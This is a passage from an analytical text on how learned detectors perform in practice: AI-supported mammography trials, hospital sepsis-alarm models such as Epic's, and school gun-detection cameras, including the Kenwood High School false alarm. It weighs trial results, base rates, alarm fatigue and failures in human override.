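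A randomised trial also measures how the software and radiologists perform together, which the early CAD studies did not do, and it can resolve cases that a test on stored images cannot. If software flags an old mammogram that radiologists had passed as clear, usually nobody examined the woman further at the time, so the flag could be a false alarm or a cancer the radiologists missed. In a trial, radiologists can recall a woman whose mammogram is flagged and do further tests to check whether she has cancer.

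The organisers checked the trial's safety after the first 80,033 women. At that stage, screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. This was enough to show that detection had not fallen with AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier counts.

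| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 83 more recalls, or about one extra recall per extra cancer. Fenton's team had estimated 157 extra recalls per extra cancer for CAD. The radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading, about the reduction expected if one examination in ten went to a second reader.

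### Cancers that appear between screenings

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so a missed cancer usually stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Interval cancers are also typically more aggressive than others, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure than the number of interval cancers, because a reader can raise it by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. If interval cancers fall, screening has caught some that would soon have caused symptoms.

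In MASAI there were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and it narrowly did so. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as an established reduction, but the trial was too small to establish one. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but these comparisons rest on even fewer cases.

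Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases and found none in the other 82, even in hindsight.

### The German PRAIM study

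PRAIM, reported by Eisemann and colleagues, included 461,818 women at 12 German sites, more than four times as many as MASAI. Two radiologists still read every examination, and it counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used Vara's software. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. For the 1.5% with the highest scores, it provided a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had first read the images without help and judged them clear. The software gave no verdict on the rest. This approach is related to CoDoC, a method for deferring to doctors that researchers have also tested on mammograms.

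Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for about every 11 alerts, compared with one extra cancer for every few thousand CAD marks. Overall, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI.

These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and weight the examinations so that the groups read with and without the software matched in their mix of radiologists and in the share tagged as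 normal.

Before weighting, radiologists found 6.4 cancers and recalled 44.5 women per thousand with AI, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 without it. Weighting more than doubled the gain in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment passed several checks, including one with a dummy treatment that should have shown no effect and showed almost none. But weighting can balance only factors the researchers recorded. If radiologists also moved the more suspicious-looking untagged examinations to their usual program, the estimates would understate the gain in cancers found and make the recall rate look too good. Random assignment would have removed this doubt. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Vara. The paper did not cover interval cancers, which were left to a later follow-up.

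### Overdiagnosis

Critics worry that some of the extra cancers AI finds are harmless, and that treating them causes surgery and anxiety for no benefit. In PRAIM, AI use was associated with one extra cancer detected per thousand women. About 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which do not always become invasive. The earlier CAD studies had shown a similar shift towards this diagnosis.

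In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets this as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable because invasive cancers are more likely to cause harm, but some small invasive cancers can grow too slowly to do so.

Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, MASAI recorded 420 in the AI group and 355 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have put about equal numbers of women with cancer in each. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cases. The rest were either found earlier than they would have been without AI or overdiagnosed. The next round of screening should help to distinguish the two, because if AI only led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the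 AI group.

The hit rate in the table counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's hit rate from 80.5% to 76%. That is still slightly above the other group's 73.8%, but the remaining difference would come entirely from the AI group's 11 fewer interval cancers, which could be due to chance.

### When the software is wrong

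In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

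| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the suggestions for those 40 mammograms, 70% were correct. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% right and a very experienced one about 71%, so only the most experienced matched the advice they were supposed to be checking. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, where software would not usually be wrong 30% of the time. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so radiologists may have done worse with wrong suggestions partly because those mammograms were harder to read.

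AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at those images when using the tool. False prompts did less damage. For healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, readers gave the correct answer 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. The team concluded that vendors should prioritise reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false prompts.

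MASAI's radiologists were open to the same bias, and the trial's results already include the harm. The software's help with some cancers outweighed whatever the radiologists lost by relaxing over others. Even with a net gain, individual women can have cancers missed that a radiologist would have caught without the software. There is a hint of this in PRAIM, where radiologists reading examinations that the software tagged as normal found one cancer per 7,700 or so examinations in the AI group and one per 4,300 or so in the other group. Those rates are based on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

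The safety net reduces this risk by having the radiologist decide first, but the "normal" tag appears in the worklist before anyone has looked at the mammogram. Thomas Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, though his experiment tested neither measure.

The bias could worsen if radiologists lose practice at reading without AI. In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in training young radiologists, who may never have worked without it. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM reported how well radiologists read once the software was taken away. A screening programme could measure this by having its radiologists read a set of mammograms with known outcomes every year without the software.

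### Other products and later versions

MASAI tested version 1.7 of one product. Eisemann and colleagues point out that the trial included little variety in sites, X-ray machines and radiologists. PRAIM tested a different product with five makes of machine, and its results were in the same direction. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD make it less likely that MASAI's result was specific to one place, but they provide little evidence about untested products.

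Manufacturers also keep changing their software. Vara updated its system ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying models three times, so the study's results come from several versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share was about 45% with both versions.

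A new trial for every version is impractical, since MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final publication. Testing an update on stored mammograms with known outcomes is a quick way to check that it has not made the scores worse. But the history of CAD showed that such tests cannot predict how radiologists will respond to a change in what the software marks, so programmes would also have to keep tracking recalls and interval cancers.

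Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

### Leaving low-risk images unread

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing the second reader for most women but did not directly test replacing the first. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, said in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

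The pressure to let software read some mammograms alone is likely to be stronger in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to eliminate. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* acknowledges that the gain in such a system is limited to faster reading unless some examinations need no human reader.

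Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of standard reading, almost the same gain as before, with 15% fewer recalls. But the group would have missed the 20 cancers that its radiologists found among almost 155,000 examinations tagged as normal.

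That trade-off looks favourable, but it is calculated from data in which people did read those images. The calculation has the same problems with non-random choice as PRAIM, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as they do now, although cancer would be more than twice as common among them. A trial could test both points by randomly assigning women with low scores to one reader or none.

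Removing the reader would also remove the quickest way to notice that the software had begun to miss more cancers, for example after an update or a change of X-ray machine. A programme could instead have radiologists read a random sample of the low-risk examinations. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 examinations tagged as normal. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two cancers that a radiologist would find, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the miss rate.

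## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The early symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use learned detectors that score every patient's risk around the clock. A sepsis alarm interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, whereas a radiologist would look at a mammogram with or without software.

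### How patient records become an alarm

The best-known detector is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical-records software of the American company Epic Systems. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and released it in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the record by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

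*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Here each *x* is an item such as temperature or a laboratory result, and each *b* is its weight. Suppose a patient with normal readings has a total of −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%. If a fever adds 0.7 and low blood pressure adds 1.1, the total rises to −2.2 and the probability to 10%. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes as new readings arrive and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

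### The Michigan validation

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not helped build the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

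Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. From these counts, the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of stays without sepsis that were flagged, was 17%. An alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which is weak evidence for a condition present in 7% of stays.

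Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because clinicians had already started treatment. Of the patients the model flagged, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of American health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened.

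The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to a later study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Signs that clinicians had already acted on

The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but its alarm then comes too late to help.

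Jenna Wiens's team at the University of Michigan tested whether a sepsis prediction tool relied on doctors' suspicions, using its scores for 77,000 patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives the results. The area under the curve was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only the scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture to look for bacteria.

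Some of that fall would happen with any detector, because a patient's readings are closer to normal early in an illness. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology", but the figures are not enough to show this. Under either explanation, the model gave doctors little warning they did not already have.

### Epic's second version

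Epic released a new version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

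*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local retraining at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston.

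| Test | Version | Area under the curve | Hit rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, retrained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

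The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, and this time the results matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 at most sites. It kept most of its accuracy, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Performance still varied from place to place. To reach a hit rate of 60%, one hospital system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more alarms or far more misses than it expected. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

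The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a case that both clinicians and the model missed does not count as a miss for the model.

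Local retraining also changes what external validation can establish, because each hospital that retrains the model has a slightly different detector that nobody else has tested. The most relevant test then uses later patients at the same hospital. For example, a team at Mass General Brigham trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

### Running the model silently

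In silent running, a system scores live patients but nobody sees its output. Mass General Brigham did this from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use the model. Unlike a test on old records, silent running includes the delays and gaps in live data. It also keeps the alarms from influencing the results. A visible alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the alarm look correct.

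In the silent test, the model gave early warning but relied partly on clinicians' actions. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, accuracy did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the area under the curve dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors also order when they are worried about sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours.

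Running a model silently cannot show how staff will respond to its alarms, a limitation shared by the early studies of mammography software. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after one hospital introduced alerts, but it compared periods before and after the change and identified patients from billing codes. If greater awareness of sepsis led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient did better.

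### How many alarms staff can answer

At that threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of encounters at Mass General Brigham, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. Fewer than 30 of those 250 had sepsis.

Counting patients also understates the work, because one patient can set off several alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated in 2026 that staff would handle 21 to 35 alarms for each sepsis case that began within the next 12 hours. If each check took five minutes, that would be roughly two to three hours of work per case.

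Tuttle and colleagues found that the usual way of reporting accuracy hides this problem. Their area of 0.86 used only each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. When the team checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. The drop is not always this large, since the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham reached 0.84 in a similar analysis.

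So many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alarms in 2023, and attributes this to workload as much as to the model's errors. If staff responded to 13% of alarms at random, and each patient had one alarm, a model that flagged 60% of septic patients would lead to a response for only about 8% of them.

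Hospitals often mute further alarms for a patient after the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this because they found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated a pause of the same length, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A pause triggered by an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one, especially in patients who are unwell for days before sepsis develops.

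### TREWS and prompt responses

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a learned detector from Johns Hopkins University, has stronger evidence of benefit. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. At one community hospital, it replaced a hand-written rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* says this rule produced a pop-up whenever a patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.

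Roy Adams and colleagues followed the use of TREWS at five hospitals for two years and published the results in 2022. The study covered 764,707 patient encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and physicians confirmed about one alarm in three. Among septic patients whom TREWS had flagged, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours than when confirmation took longer, after adjustment for symptoms and severity, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14% and 18%, a difference of one death per 30 patients.

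However, nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response at random. Freethink points out that a delayed response may reflect a small or overwhelmed care team, which could harm patients with or without an alarm. Suppose 14% of septic patients die on calm wards and 20% on overloaded ones, and staff promptly confirm 80% of alarms on calm wards and 40% on overloaded ones. If both types of ward have the same number of septic patients, then even if the alarms had no effect, 16% of patients with a prompt confirmation would die, compared with 18.5% of the rest.

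The patients' illnesses may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Clinicians can quickly confirm an alarm for someone with textbook signs of sepsis, and would probably have treated that patient quickly anyway. A patient with a confusing illness may wait longer for a diagnosis and be more likely to die. Adams's team adjusted for many such factors and described the result as an association. It is good evidence that patients do better when clinicians respond promptly, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives, because the comparison did not include similar patients without the system.

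*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened after hospitals started using sepsis alarms. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### Regulatory clearance and monitoring after release

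On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis detector from Bayesian Health, a company that cites the TREWS study as evidence for its alarms. It was the first clearance for a system that continuously monitors all adult patients, including those nobody yet suspects of having sepsis. Physicians reviewed the records of possible cases to determine which were sepsis, instead of relying on billing codes or antibiotic orders alone.

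The clearance summary from the FDA (2026) covers 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, 233 of them with sepsis. The device detected 79.4% of the sepsis cases (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The plan had required the whole interval to lie above 80%, so the device failed that test. It passed the matching test for patients without sepsis, with a false-alarm rate of 10.5%. The FDA cleared it after judging, on the evidence as a whole, that it was equivalent to an earlier product meant only for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

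Only 11.7% of the device's 1,895 alarms were correct, and alarms raised up to 24 hours after sepsis began counted as correct. About 19% of flagged patient stays were true cases. Epic's second version had a similar percentage but a lower hit rate, though the hospitals and definitions differed. The device's inputs include medications and consultation orders, and the summary gives no separate result for alarms raised before clinicians had acted. It is therefore unclear how often the device flags sepsis before a clinician suspects it, as Bayesian Health (2026) advertises. The company also states that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alarms in time, but it omits the caution that Adams's team attached to that result.

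Medicare has since approved an additional payment for hospitals that use the device, as Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September. Medicare also paid extra for mammography software before large studies found no benefit from it.

The FDA summary describes a plan to monitor the device's accuracy after release, investigate any decline and inform users. This is needed because patients and treatment change over time, a form of distribution shift. Mayo Clinic Platform says unexpected changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic caused trouble for sepsis prediction. Dutta and colleagues calculated accuracy week by week and found no decline, but their test lasted less than six months.

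Once staff can see the alarms, a fall in measured accuracy becomes harder to interpret. If an alarm leads to early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, a correct warning may be recorded as a false alarm. The alarm can also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues partly checked for this in 2026 by comparing the rate of recorded sepsis with the rate in earlier years, and found no significant change. Running both versions without showing staff the alarms would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms for patient care and could not switch them off.

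## Gun-detecting cameras in schools

A false report of a gun at a school can bring armed police to a child, whereas a false sepsis alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's or doctor's time. This happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, when a learned detector wrongly identified a student's snack bag as a gun. Three officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed him.

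### The alert at Kenwood High School

The detector, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches video from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. The company's monitoring staff check any image that scores above a set threshold before they forward it to the school district (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), district safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, which should end the matter. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations for information only.

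Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The table follows the district's timeline, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
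| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The lawsuit alleges that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one officer then said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". The harm from this false alarm therefore depended partly on how the students reacted.

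The Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education, a state watchdog, found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket. That fits Allen's account to The Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed the way the bag was lit. People looking at the same image could make the same mistake, and Omnilert's monitoring staff did pass it on. The company wants them to forward anything that could be a firearm because it considers a missed gun the worst outcome. That threshold is sensible as long as forwarding an image only leads to somebody else looking at it.

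Omnilert said afterwards that the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said it "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Both statements fairly describe events up to 7:06, but the harm came later. When the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled", WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports.

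### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal said she had tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

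The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation. If he is right, she overruled three reviewers who had seen the same picture. The inspector general's account puts more of the blame on the notifications and training, though it relies partly on what the principal said. Investigators could not confirm that the district had trained its administrators in person before switching the system on, because the district produced no attendance records.

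For an override to work, the person making it needs:

- the authority to stop the action;
- enough time to decide before the action does harm;
- a channel that reaches the people carrying out the action, even if they have already started.

The reviewers at Kenwood had plenty of time, and cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal called anyone. They had the authority to close the alert in Omnilert, but could not stop a colleague from reporting it to the police separately. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Forbidding staff to call the police themselves would be dangerous if a gun were real, so improving the channel for telling staff about cancellations is the better remedy.

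The cancellation was a separate message, like the calls to cease fire that USS Gettysburg's crew missed or ignored, so the original picture looked as urgent as before. If the link had opened a page marked "cancelled", the principal would have seen the decision when she looked at the image. The police could also have checked. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, yet the officers who went to the school were looking for a person with a weapon. A dispatcher could ask the district's safety office about an alert while the cars are on their way, and radio the officers if the office had cancelled it. This would not delay the response if the gun were real.

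The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations. It could go further and send principals only validated alerts, but people inside the building would then lose up to two minutes of warning in a real attack.

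The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not settle the question, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes on people with darker skin or in the places where some students gather. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students on the same cameras would be better evidence. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which cannot be determined by testing the software.

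### How many alerts involve a real gun

From November 2023 to November 2025, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. This means that of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this is too simple, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

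Nobody has published how many real guns pass in front of the district's cameras each year, so a base-rate calculation needs some assumptions.

| Quantity | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 61 million | 7,000 cameras, assumed to run day and night |
| False alarms sent to the district | 4,380 | 12 a day, the figure Engel gives, assumed to mean forwarded alerts |
| Real guns in view of a camera | 5 | Assumed |
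| Real guns detected | 4 | Assumed hit rate of 80% |

On these figures, about one alert in 1,100 shows a real gun, even though the system raises only one false alarm per 14,000 hours of video, or about 19 months of continuous footage from one camera. With 20 guns a year instead of five, it would be about one alert in 275. For half of the alerts to be real, the system could raise only four false alarms a year across the district, or one per 1,750 years of footage from a single camera.

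Human review is therefore essential, and it takes little time. Checking 4,380 alerts at two minutes each would take a reviewer about 146 hours a year. In the first round of review, the monitoring staff discard 96% of flags, which makes each remaining flag about 25 times more likely to show a real gun, provided they never discard a flag that does.

The lawsuit alleges that the software gave Allen's image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If that number were calibrated, nine in ten such alerts would be real, which is hard to reconcile with the district's record unless scores that high are very rare. The developers may have calibrated the score on a test set in which half the images contained guns, in which case a score of 90% would represent a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in 100,000 objects the software assessed at the school were a gun, Bayes' rule would reduce the 90% to about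 0.01%. A reviewer who sees "90%" beside a picture cannot know this unless the vendor explains how it calculated the number.

Some false alarms still bring the police. After the system flagged a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same county, officers went to the school and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

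### The case for watching the cameras

In most schools with security cameras, nobody watches every camera, and staff often look at the footage only after something has happened. Dmitry Sokolowski, founder of the rival company VOLT AI, argues in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that the same cameras could help people respond during an incident. Omnilert claims that in most school shootings, including those at Sandy Hook and Uvalde, the attackers were outside and visible on camera before they went in.

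Reviewing an alert before calling police could use up most of the time a camera gains. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. Suppose police take that long to reach a school, and a camera shows an attacker's gun three minutes before the first shot. If someone called police immediately, officers would arrive three minutes after the shooting began, compared with six minutes if the call came at the first shot. If reviewers spent two minutes on the alert before calling, officers would arrive five minutes after the shooting began.

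Staff could lock the doors while reviewers are still checking an alert, since a needless lockdown is less dangerous than a needless armed response. But 12 false alarms a day across the district's 165 schools would mean about 27 lockdowns a year at each school, and people might soon stop taking them seriously. Faster review, or better filtering before the alert reaches the school, would help more.

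There is little evidence that the cameras have prevented harm. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said the school district and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement quoting him describes none of them.

The system can also miss a gun. In January 2025 a student with a handgun killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. An injured student has sued the company, alleging that it did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims. Human reviewers cannot catch such a miss because they never receive an image to check.

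In February 2026, Montgomery County, also in Maryland, announced a free trial of VOLT AI at three high schools. The next day a student shot a classmate at a fourth high school. Sokolowski conceded in WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026) that "the weapon has to be visible". He also said that his system would never make the Kenwood error, because people check every alert and can replay the seconds before and after it. The extra footage should help reviewers, but people also reviewed Omnilert's alerts, and at Kenwood the district's reviewers correctly rejected the alert. Sokolowski's assurance does not cover someone acting on an alert after reviewers have rejected it.

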